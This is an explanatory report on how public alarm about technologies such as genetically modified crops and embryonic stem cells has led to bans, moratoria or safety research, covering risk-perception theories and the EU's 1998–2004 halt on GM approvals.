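# When public alarm about a technology produces bans rather than safety research

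## What public alarm can lead to

In November 2005, Swiss voters halted the commercial growing of genetically modified crops for five years. Their government then funded research into the effects of these crops through the Swiss National Science Foundation's programme *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. In 2001, by contrast, US President George W. Bush responded to a dispute over embryonic stem cells by limiting federal funding for research on them, which he announced in his *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*.

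Both governments were responding to public alarm, meaning widespread worry about a technology, strong enough that politicians feel pressure to act. Alarm may build over years or rise suddenly after a trigger event, whether or not that event bears on the technology's real danger. Governments may respond by banning the technology or by paying scientists to study the danger, and quite often they do both.

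### The range of responses

A ban is a legal prohibition with no end date. Most countries banned cloning human beings after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. In 1995, governments agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering technology towards safety, Sandberg counts both among the more successful attempts at restraint.

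A moratorium is a halt that a law or an agreement declares temporary, but it can last a long time. The Swiss parliament has extended its moratorium several times, most recently to the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the SECB, the Swiss biosafety committee. When authorities stop granting approvals without a law declaring a halt, this is a de facto moratorium. The European Union had one on new genetically modified foods for six years, until May 2004, according to a news report on the website of GRAIN, an organisation that supports small farmers.

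Lawmakers can also allow a technology but change its liability regime, the rules on who pays when it causes loss. Under strict liability, people who cause damage must pay for it even if they broke no rule. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed to write national liability laws for the victims of environmental damage.

Governments can also respond through their budgets. They may withdraw public money from a line of work, as the US Congress did in 1996 for research that destroys or harms human embryos, or redirect the money to work that fewer people object to. Neither step makes the work illegal, so private laboratories can continue it. Governments may also fund research into the danger itself.

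Bans and research can occur together. EKAH, the federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, notes that the Swiss moratorium stopped commercial growing but still allowed research and experimental plantings. It adds that parliament first extended the moratorium partly because the government wanted to wait for the results of its research programme. A halt can therefore leave time for research, and may be extended because that research is unfinished.

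### Three kinds of research

Risk assessment research tests whether a technology does harm, and how much. Eleven projects of this kind in the Swiss programme looked for environmental damage from genetically modified wheat, maize and strawberries, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists*.

Hazard-reducing research makes the technology itself safer. One worry about genetically modified organisms is that their genes will escape into wild species. Some biologists are therefore trying to build organisms that use a different genetic code from the rest of nature, so that any escaped genes would be useless to other living things. Sandberg describes this work and Safe Genes, a US military research programme on ways to control and reverse gene editing.

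Substitute research seeks the same benefit in a way that avoids what people object to. In his 2001 address, Bush said the government would spend $250 million that year on research into stem cells from adults, umbilical cords, placentas and animals, which can be obtained without destroying an embryo.

Safety research either assesses a technology's risks or reduces its hazards. Research on substitutes does neither, because even a good substitute doesn't make the original technology less dangerous or help scientists understand its dangers. A government can therefore spend heavily in response to public alarm without funding any safety research.

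### Genetically modified crops and embryonic stem cells

Genetically modified (GM) crops have genes that scientists changed in the laboratory rather than by ordinary breeding. Biologists developed the technique in the 1970s and have used it to give plants many traits, but farmers grow only two of them on a large scale, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by a committee of twenty experts for the US National Academies of science, engineering and medicine. Insect-resistant crops carry genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and make a bacterial protein that destroys the digestive cells of certain insects that eat it. Herbicide-resistant crops survive a weedkiller that would otherwise kill them, so farmers can spray the whole field. In 2015, crops with one or both traits covered about 12 per cent of the world's planted cropland and 83 per cent of the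 land under soybeans.

Opponents feared for health, food security and the environment, the three dangers Greenpeace named on the day of the vote in *Swiss vote 'no' to genetically engineered crops* (2005). The National Academies committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It did find that weeds in many places had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the herbicide that most GM crops tolerate, and that in India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, had widely become resistant to two Bt toxins. The committee declined to judge GM crops in general, because a trait that changes a crop's nutritional content has little in common with one that kills insects.

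Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules exempting some gene-edited plants from the EU's law on GM organisms. As a result, a plant altered in a laboratory no longer always counts as genetically modified in European law.

Embryonic stem cells are cells from an early embryo that can become any tissue. The embryos are typically four or five days old, according to *Stem Cell Basics*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, and are left over from fertility treatment and donated by the patients. At that age, an embryo is a microscopic hollow ball with a cluster of about thirty cells at one end. Researchers take out the cluster and grow it in the laboratory. If the culture succeeds, the cells keep dividing indefinitely and form a "line" that scientists can share with other laboratories. James Thomson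 first grew human cells this way in 1998, as Philbrick recounts in *President George W. Bush's Announcement on Stem Cells, 9 August 2001*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) mentions hopes of growing dopamine-producing cells for people with Parkinson's disease, insulin-producing cells for diabetics, and heart muscle for people who have had heart attacks.

Extracting embryonic stem cells destroys the embryo, and most of the opposition started from that fact. Bush compared each embryo to a snowflake. He asked whether embryos were already human life, and whether scientists should put them to good use if clinics were going to discard them anyway. He also feared the research might lead to the cloning of people for spare organs. But the main objection was to destroying embryos, and it would have stood even if every treatment had worked perfectly.

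### Fear of harm and moral objection

The two disputes differ in whether people fear harm or object on moral grounds. People who fear harm worry about consequences, such as a crop making people ill or its genes spreading, and safety research can in principle confirm or ease that fear. People with a moral objection think the act is wrong whatever its consequences, so safety research does not answer them, though research into substitutes sometimes can. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to destroy an embryo will not change position because the resulting treatment passed a safety trial, but may well accept a method that spares the embryo.

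Psychologists have argued for a decade over whether opposition to GM food is simply fear of harm. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans for *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* and found that 64 per cent opposed genetic modification of food. Of those opponents, 71 per cent agreed that the law should prohibit it no matter the risks and benefits. These "absolute" opponents were more disgusted than other respondents at the thought of eating GM food.

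*No Absolutism Here* (2016) reanalysed the data and found that, among the supposed absolutists, perceived harm explained thirty times as much of the variation in moral judgement as disgust did. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* then reported five new studies of the survey question used to identify them. Most of the supposed absolutists had either misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the wording and screened out people who could not answer, absolutism fell to near zero. Most opponents were willing to welcome GM food after imagining a world in which it was safe and useful.

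Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) followed up in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* with nationally representative samples from three countries, 1,599 people in all. Among opponents, 93 per cent in France, 87 per cent in Germany and 81 per cent in the United States took the absolute position. These people were also less willing to eat GM food and readier to campaign against it, and they tended to show "quantity insensitivity", objecting to a little of something about as much as to a lot. Quantity insensitivity is hard to explain by fear of harm, but fear could explain the avoidance and campaigning. The likeliest reading is that many people use "whatever the risks" as a forceful way of saying they think the risks are high, while a smaller group really would be unmoved by any safety result. Nobody has settled how large that group is.

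### The precautionary principle

Officials who want to restrict a technology before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its standard wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is weaker than the principle's reputation suggests, because it doesn't specify which measures to take or how much evidence is needed to establish a threat.

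In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission says officials may invoke the principle when scientists have evaluated a possible harm as completely as they can but still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials can then respond with anything from a binding law to a research project or a recommendation. A total ban is sometimes out of proportion to the risk and sometimes the only possible response. Whatever officials choose, they should review it as the science develops and make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. Laws that require approval before sale put this burden of proof on the company, treating a product as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show that it is safe.

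World trade rules similarly allow a country to restrict a product provisionally on health grounds when the evidence is insufficient, but require it to seek the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The European Commission interprets "provisionally" as depending on the progress of knowledge, with no fixed time limit. In theory, then, a precautionary halt carries a duty to do research, and a government that imposes the halt but never does the research has applied only part of the principle.

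Critics doubt that the precautionary principle constrains anyone. Majone (2002) called the precautionary approach "deeply ambiguous" because it lacks clear definitions and sound logical foundations, and observed that even the European Commission admits that governments may use it to disguise protectionism. The principle also offers little to people who object to a technology on moral grounds, because it covers possible damage to the environment and to human, animal or plant health, and it treats more evidence as the remedy for doubt. The Commission left room for values in one place, when it called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility".

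### Whether a ban is a failure

Critics of bans point to the benefits lost. The National Academies committee found that Bt maize and cotton had brought yields closer to their potential where the target insects did heavy damage and farmers had no practical chemical control. It also found that growers of these crops sprayed less insecticide. However, there was no sign in US farm statistics that GM traits had substantially sped up long-run yield growth.

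Halting a technology can also limit what people learn about it. The same committee had to limit its review mostly to two traits in three crops, using data from the few countries that had grown them for a long time. Where farmers never plant a crop, researchers can learn only part of how it would behave over twenty years on working farms from field trials.

Critics also complain that bans drive away researchers whose work the law doesn't cover. After the Swiss vote, the industry association EuropaBio regretted the result for Switzerland as a place for research and innovation, even though the halt covered only commercial growing, as Bionity's *Swiss vote to ban GM crops deprives farmers of choice* (2005) reported. EuropaBio had an obvious interest in saying so, but Sandberg argues that decades of prohibition have also drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, while production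 and use remain widespread. In his view, bans deter researchers far more easily than criminals, because researchers work openly, try to obey the law and need funding. Campaigners for the Swiss ban said they had nothing against research and wanted more time to consider the risks, according to Swissinfo.

Those who defend bans as a legitimate democratic choice start from the question of who should decide. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, dealt with genetic research. In the mid-1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms agreed to a voluntary moratorium on their own experiments while they worked out safety rules. In June 1976, on the evening the federal government announced guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing and said, "No one person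 or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, knowing that the city might ban the work if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal guidelines, and in February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Because the city never imposed a ban, the case is better evidence for public control of a technology than for prohibition, though the threat of prohibition seems to have helped the talks along.

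A ban may also be the safest course, especially when the harm would be irreversible. The International Committee of the Red Cross praised the protocol on blinding lasers because governments acted before there were victims. How much a ban improves safety depends on the technology. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight and have strong reasons to want it. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Greenpeace welcomed the Swiss vote and said the halt would help defend against the risks of GM crops, but acknowledged that field trials would continue, as would imports of products from animals raised on GM feed.

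## Theories of why alarm ends in a ban or in research

Social scientists have developed several theories of how worry about a danger spreads and turns into law. Most of these researchers wanted to explain why governments sometimes act forcefully against dangers that experts consider small, so the theories deal more with bans and other restrictions than with research. Each theory still has implications for research, many of them discouraging.

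### Social amplification of risk

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain events such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and his colleagues thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about genetic engineering. Conventional risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, leaves out effects like these.

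Their explanation borrows from communications theory, in which a transmitter can strengthen or weaken the messages it passes on. Scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies and friends receive signals about a danger from an accident or a scientific finding. They ignore some of these signals, attach values and symbols to others, and pass on the result. A large volume of reports can raise concern however accurate the reports are, and so can drama, disputes between experts, and images such as the mushroom cloud.

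People then interpret the news partly by what they think it is a sign of. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because people feel they understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetics laboratory can cause great concern, because people take it to mean that nobody properly understands or controls the danger.

A reaction to a risk has effects of its own, and other people react to those effects. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

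Kasperson and colleagues' framework predicts that amplified worry will produce a stronger response, but not which kind. They list effects such as political pressure, changes in monitoring and regulation, and higher liability and insurance costs, but not research. The framework also gives reasons to doubt that research would calm people. If experts argue over a study's findings, the public may conclude that nobody understands the danger.

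Alarm can also influence which dangers scientists study. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Amid public concern about food and groundwater, the EPA concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source.

The framework's main weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. A strong reaction counts as amplification, and a weak one, such as public indifference to radon gas in homes, counts as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict specific public responses. Part of it is supported by a later experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, described in Jagiello and Hills (2018), in which perceived risk grew as people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain.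 This result helps explain how alarm grows, but not how governments respond to it.

### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) goes further in explaining why officials act before the evidence is available. It starts from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Because people get most of their examples from each other and the media, one person's expressed fear makes the danger seem more plausible to the next.

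Public alarm keeps spreading for two reasons. Some people know little about the risk and reasonably assume that so many worried neighbours can't all be wrong. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or even join in, because they don't want to look callous or stupid. This makes the fear seem more widely shared than it is. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and they call the activists, companies or officials who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

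Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. After residents complained in the late 1970s, officials ordered tests, which found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The EPA reported that the levels were not threatening, but the local health department gave residents figures without explaining them, and fear kept growing. In 1980 a study commissioned by the Justice Department reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it to the press before peer review, and other scientists later discredited it. An expert panel appointed by the state governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but had no appreciable influence on events. That year President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress passed the Superfund law,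 which committed $1.6 billion over five years to cleaning up waste sites.

In 1989 the public became alarmed about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. Its manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year safety study when an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, used the preliminary results to estimate that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the estimate. Demand for apples had collapsed by the time the EPA announced its own estimate of one in 111,000, which it later lowered to one in 250,000. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year, without any legal ban.

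Kuran and Sunstein argue that no official is eager to tell worried parents to wait for more research. During a cascade, anyone who asks for time seems indifferent to the victims, so the theory predicts fast and visible action. That action need not be a ban. Love Canal, for example, led to relocation and a clean-up fund. Research may still go on, but officials have little reason to wait for it, and rushed or leaked findings can increase the alarm.

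The theory is less useful for judging how often this happens. Kuran and Sunstein chose cases that illustrated the mechanism well, so the cases can't show how many alarms end in research instead. The facts of the cases are also open to dispute. Kuran and Sunstein cite a 1998 newspaper article arguing that solid science lay behind the Alar episode, and they say their general argument does not depend on any one example. They also accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Whether a cascade has misled people depends on how dangerous the thing really is, and people may not know that at the time.

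As a remedy, they propose protecting civil servants from sudden public pressure and requiring peer review and cost-benefit analysis. But officials make mistakes too, and Viscusi and Gayer give examples of government policies shaped by behavioural and political biases.

### Probability neglect

Availability cascades make a danger seem more likely than it is. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes a different error, in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. The error is greatest when the outcome arouses strong emotion.

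The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee, which Sunstein reports. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the loss was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, close to what the odds would justify. When the bad outcome was a painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so the probability made much less difference.

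Sunstein ran a similar experiment with 83 law students, asking what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, a tenfold increase in risk raised the average answer from $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, the same increase raised it from $133 to $241, a smaller proportional rise. The difference between the two rises was not statistically significant, so this experiment adds only weak support.

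People also value eliminating a risk more than reducing it by the same amount, so cutting it from 1 per cent to zero pleases them far more than cutting it from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. This may be why a ban appeals more than research. A ban appears to remove the danger altogether, while a study can at best show that the danger is small, which won't reassure people who pay little attention to probability. Sunstein expects governments to regulate heavily in such cases, and cites evidence that discussing a tiny risk can increase concern even when most of what people hear is reassuring.

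Sunstein acknowledges an important limit to the theory of probability neglect. When nobody can estimate how likely a danger is, it may be sensible to concentrate on the worst case. New technologies often pose dangers of this kind, and research may be the only way to get an estimate. An alarmed public that asks for a halt before any studies exist is therefore not necessarily neglecting probability, because there may be no reliable estimate to consider.

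### What experts may leave out

Critics object more broadly that these theories treat expert estimates as the correct measure of danger. Experts mostly count expected deaths and injuries. Other people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, who bears it and who benefits. Kasperson and colleagues made this point in 1988 and argued that amplification can correct for what technical assessments omit. Kuran and Sunstein likewise accept that people have good reasons to care about these differences.

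In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's work, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) extend the objection. They argue that decisions about risk endorse one contested vision of society over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They concede that hiding it may protect the law from divisive and illiberal politics. They argue that those who want the public to have a say need procedures that are both rational and respectful of people with different cultural outlooks.

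Sunstein agrees that people care about fairness and suffering as well as the number of deaths, but he maintains that people who ignore a harm's probability are reasoning badly, not expressing a different value. The electric-shock experiment supports him because only the probability of the shock changed. Other evidence is harder to interpret. Researchers led by Peter Sandman found that people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon at the same stated risk, a difference about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk. Sunstein thinks this happened because emotion crowded out probability. But radon seeps naturally out of the ground, while a company or government puts nuclear waste near people's homes, and people can resent a danger that someone else imposes without misjudging its probability.

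Which side is right affects what research can achieve. If people have misjudged the probability, a trusted study may help. Sandman's group found that information from a trusted, neutral source could reduce the sense of threat considerably. If people object to having no control, a better estimate of the risk doesn't address their objection. They may want consent, compensation or inspections like those the residents of Cambridge asked for.

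### Dangerous dogs and hasty laws

Research on hasty regulation examines how governments respond when a shocking event fills the news and politicians feel they must act at once. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, compared how Western European states regulated dangerous dogs. They found that in certain political conditions, even a single dog bite could confront policymakers with a kind of "forced choice". Such a crisis may temporarily remove the usual obstacles to new policy. But their closer comparison of Germany and the United Kingdom showed that institutions still influenced each government's response.

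Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is the best-known example. After a series of attacks and a media campaign, the government tried to eradicate several breeds known for fighting, notably the pit bull terrier, and created a tougher offence for owners of any breed who failed to control their dogs in public. Parliament amended the Act in 1997 and 2014, according to *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025). In September 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the government would also ban the American XL Bully, which Weir (2024), in *Dangerous Dogs*, calls "another reactive action". The ban followed media reports of fatal attacks, according to Berry (2024) in *Breed bans are a failed policy response to dog attacks*.

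In a 2023 position paper, the British Veterinary Association (BVA) cites a review that found no significant reduction in dog bites five years after the Act, and says that hospital admissions for dog bites and strikes in England have risen steadily since.

A minister can announce a ban on a dog breed within days, while a study of why dogs bite may produce nothing to announce for years, so sudden media attention should favour a ban over research. But if institutions shape the response, similar scares should have different results in different countries, and governments that already have research bodies and budgets may find it easier to respond with research. Testing this requires comparing real cases.

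Critics of the "hasty law" account argue that it makes the politicians look more foolish than they were. LCCSA's *Muzzling the menace* (2012), an article on the website of a London solicitors' association, calls the usual story a caricature of a genuine attempt to respond to public concern. Spark's *Striking the balance* (2023) criticises the Act but notes Hood's earlier assessment that it was less of a universal failure than people often suggest. Dogs are also an imperfect guide to new technologies. People have lived with them for thousands of years, so a government would learn less by waiting for research on dogs than on a new crop or medical treatment.

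### When a study can change the decision

People may prefer a ban to research out of fear or haste, but someone who weighs the odds correctly may prefer one too. The following example and its numbers are invented to show how.

Suppose a government must either allow a technology or ban it. Allowing it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 90 if it is harmful, while a ban gives 0. If *p* is the chance that the technology is harmful, allowing it is worth on average:

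10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p* = 10 − 100*p*

This is above zero only when *p* is below 0.1, so without further information the government should allow the technology below that point and ban it above.

Now suppose the government can order a study first. The study clears a safe technology 90 per cent of the time, but it also clears a harmful one 10 per cent of the time. A government that allows the technology if the study clears it, and bans it otherwise, can expect:

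0.9 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.1 × 90 × *p* = 9 − 18*p*

The study's value is this figure minus the best result the government could get without the study. If following the study would give a worse result, the government can ignore it, and the study is worth nothing.

| Chance of harm (*p*) | Best result without the study | Result of following the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 (allow) | 8.64 | 0.64 |
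| 0.1 | 0 (allow or ban) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 (ban) | −1.8 | 0 |

The study can change the government's decision only when *p* is between about 0.012 and 0.5. At *p* = 0.02 the government would allow the technology without the study, which would only occasionally catch a harmful one. At *p* = 0.1 the government could decide either way without the study, so the study is most useful. At *p* = 0.6 the government would ban the technology whatever the study found, because even a favourable result would leave a 14 per cent chance of harm, which is still too high.

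Some alarm makes research more valuable, because nobody pays to investigate a danger they consider negligible, but beyond a certain point more alarm makes it less valuable. People who ignore probability and think only about the worst case behave as though *p*, the probability of harm, were close to 1, where a study is worth nothing.

Support for research also depends on how far people trust the study. If it wrongly clears a harmful technology 1 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, the highest chance of harm at which the study is worth doing rises from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. If people believe the error rate is 50 per cent, perhaps because the manufacturer paid for the study, that limit falls to about 17 per cent. Two people who both put the chance of harm at 30 per cent can therefore disagree about research. One who accepts the 10 per cent error rate values the study at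 3.6, while one who suspects a rate of 50 per cent sees no point in it. A more reliable study would persuade the second person only if they believed it was more reliable.

A larger feared loss has a similar effect. If the loss from harm is 990 instead of 90, the upper limit for the original study falls to about 8 per cent. A study must therefore be more accurate to justify taking the risk when the possible disaster is worse.

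A moral objection, such as the one to destroying embryos, adds a fixed loss to allowing the technology. If that loss is more than 10, a ban is always the better choice, so the study is worthless at any value of *p*.

The example covers only risk assessment research, which estimates *p* without changing it. Research that reduces the hazard can be valuable even when alarm is high. At *p* = 0.6 the government would ban the technology, but if engineers could cut the chance of harm to 0.05, allowing it would be worth 5.

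The example also assumes a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses. In practice a company may fight a ban on a harmful product, and campaigners or competitors may want to keep a ban on a safe one. Either side may commission studies to win the argument, which gives the public a reason to distrust those studies.

Finally, the study in the example is finished before the government has to choose, whereas real studies can take years. *Social Control of Technological Risks* sets out the resulting dilemma, which the historian David Collingridge described. Early on, people know too little about a technology to regulate it well. By the time they know more, businesses and users depend on it and resist control. The article argues that the dilemma is often less severe than it sounds, because many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing known pollutants.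 Where the danger is unfamiliar, a moratorium can allow time for study before businesses and users depend on the technology. The government gives up some of the technology's benefits while it waits, but it can still act on what the study finds.

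## Genetically modified crops in the European Union: a halt on approvals alongside large safety programmes

From 1998 until 2004, the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops or foods. It had begun funding research into the safety of GM organisms long before the halt, and it spent more on it afterwards. The researchers found little to justify fear of the technology as a whole. Their findings did not end the halt, because the governments that led it were waiting for new laws.

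### Opposition between 1996 and 1999

The EU regulated GM crops before most Europeans took an interest in them. A 1990 directive required companies to get approval before selling a GM organism or releasing it into the environment. The EU approved eighteen between 1992 and the halt, according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service.

Three events then triggered public alarm, though only the second involved GM food. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people. Later that year the first shipments of GM soya from the United States reached Europe. In February 1997 Scottish scientists presented Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

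Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, describes how quickly coverage of Dolly the cloned sheep changed. One British headline celebrated a world first, but within a day newspapers were using phrases such as "Hitler's dream", and within three days they were writing about eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell, a social psychologist, suggests that mad cow disease and other food scares had also made people more wary of food. In his 1999 survey, Europeans were neutral about GM crops and opposed to GM food, but they still strongly supported genetic testing and medicines made with modified bacteria, so most were not rejecting biotechnology as a whole.

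The survey was part of Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion polling. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. Gaskell's group counted as opponents those who found it risky, useless and unacceptable and did not want it encouraged. Supporters gave the opposite answers, though some of them accepted that there was a risk. Together, these people made up the "decided public". Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, give the share of supporters by country, and the rest of the decided public were opponents:

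| Opponents of GM food, % of the decided public | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 | 75 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | 55 | 58 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | 60 | 46 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | 52 | 70 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 | 52 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 | 26 |

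Among people in the EU with a definite view on GM food, the share opposed rose from 39 to 53 per cent between 1996 and 1999. These figures overstate the growth in opposition because they exclude about half of the people surveyed, who gave mixed or incomplete answers. Among everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 per cent.

### Supermarkets and national bans

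A small British supermarket chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its products. Larger chains followed, and according to Gaskell they acted mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they thought the food unsafe. Shoppers took the removals as evidence of danger, much as Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades would predict. People in discussions held by Gaskell's group said they had been "eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us".

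The 1990 directive had a safeguard clause that allowed a member state to prohibit an approved product on its own territory. Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg used it between 1997 and 2000 against three types of GM maize and two of GM rapeseed, according to FoodNavigator's *Monsanto GM ingredient rejected* (2004).

The EU's scientific advisers found no new evidence to support Austria's bans on two of the maize types. But Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, decided against taking governments to court while the EU was rewriting its rules, according to a news report on the website of IATP, an American farm policy institute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later proposed making the five countries repeal their bans. Representatives of the member states rejected the proposal in November 2004, and environment ministers upheld the bans in June 2005, according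 to *Environment Council* (2005), by the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU.

### The declarations of June 1999

EU environment ministers met in June 1999 to revise the 1990 directive. The Independent reported that France asked for a formal moratorium, but the others refused after Britain objected that it would be illegal. A British minister told parliament that the EU ministers' lawyers had also advised them that they could not suspend a directive still in force (Hansard, 1999).

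Some governments therefore announced how they would vote, in two declarations included in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), published by the Danish parliament. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would work to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden declared that they would authorise no GM product until someone had shown that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

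The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that the halt on approvals would be "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

Research could not satisfy the first group, because its condition was a change in the law. The second group asked for evidence that scientists can't supply, since no study can rule out every adverse effect.

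Public opinion only partly explains which governments took the lead. Opposition was high in Greece, Luxembourg, France and Denmark. But Italy joined them with 51 per cent of people who had formed an opinion opposed, while Britain resisted a moratorium with 53 per cent opposed. It also mattered who held office, since Trittin and the French environment minister, Dominique Voynet, both belonged to Green parties.

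### How five governments could stop approvals

The EU described its approval procedure to a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, as recorded in the panel's report, *European Communities* (WTO, 2006). A company applied to one member state, whose authorities assessed the product. If their assessment was favourable, the other member states received the file, and if none objected, the company received approval valid throughout the EU.

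If the states could not resolve an objection, the decision moved to EU level. The Commission consulted a scientific committee and sent a proposal to a committee of national representatives. If the representatives did not approve it by a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes, it went to the ministers, who could adopt or reject it by the same kind of majority.

The fifteen member states then had a total of 87 votes, and a qualified majority needed 62, so any group with 26 votes could block one. France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, which made 30.

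This let the five governments prevent a vote in favour, but it did not give them a veto. If the ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt the decision itself. BioWorld reported that after the 1999 declaration the Commission told the governments it was legally obliged to keep processing applications, and Wallström later said there was "no legal basis for the standstill", but no approvals followed. The halt therefore depended on both a blocking minority and a Commission unwilling to override it, at a time when twelve of the fifteen governments had publicly declared their reluctance.

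The EU stopped approving GM crops after April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), and all GM products after October 1998, according to the American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. The governments declared their position in June 1999. The WTO panel found that a moratorium existed from then until August 2003, but its finding ends there only because the WTO set up the panel that month. The EU approved its next GM product in May 2004, so the halt on all approvals lasted about five and a half years.

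The EU spent most of that time making laws. A directive adopted in 2001 required stricter risk assessment, monitoring after sale and the removal of harmful antibiotic-resistance genes, which scientists use to identify modified cells. It also limited first approvals to ten years. The directive took effect in October 2002, and companies had to resubmit their pending applications by January 2003. The EU then passed separate laws on labelling and traceability.

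The Commission tried to restart approvals before those laws were ready. In October 2001 several governments refused, and Germany's agriculture minister called the idea "incomprehensible and groundless", according to *Commission presents GMO research projects*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The same article announced the results of fifteen years of EU research on GM safety.

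### The trade ruling and the European defence

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in May 2003, and the panel ruled in September 2006. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a page by the Office of the US Trade Representative, the panel found that the EU had caused undue delay by applying a general de facto moratorium, and had also unduly delayed decisions on 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint. The panel rejected claims that the moratorium broke the rules on scientific evidence and risk assessment, but found that all the national bans did, because the governments had not produced risk assessments that met the WTO's definition. These bans came closest to precaution without the accompanying duty to investigate.

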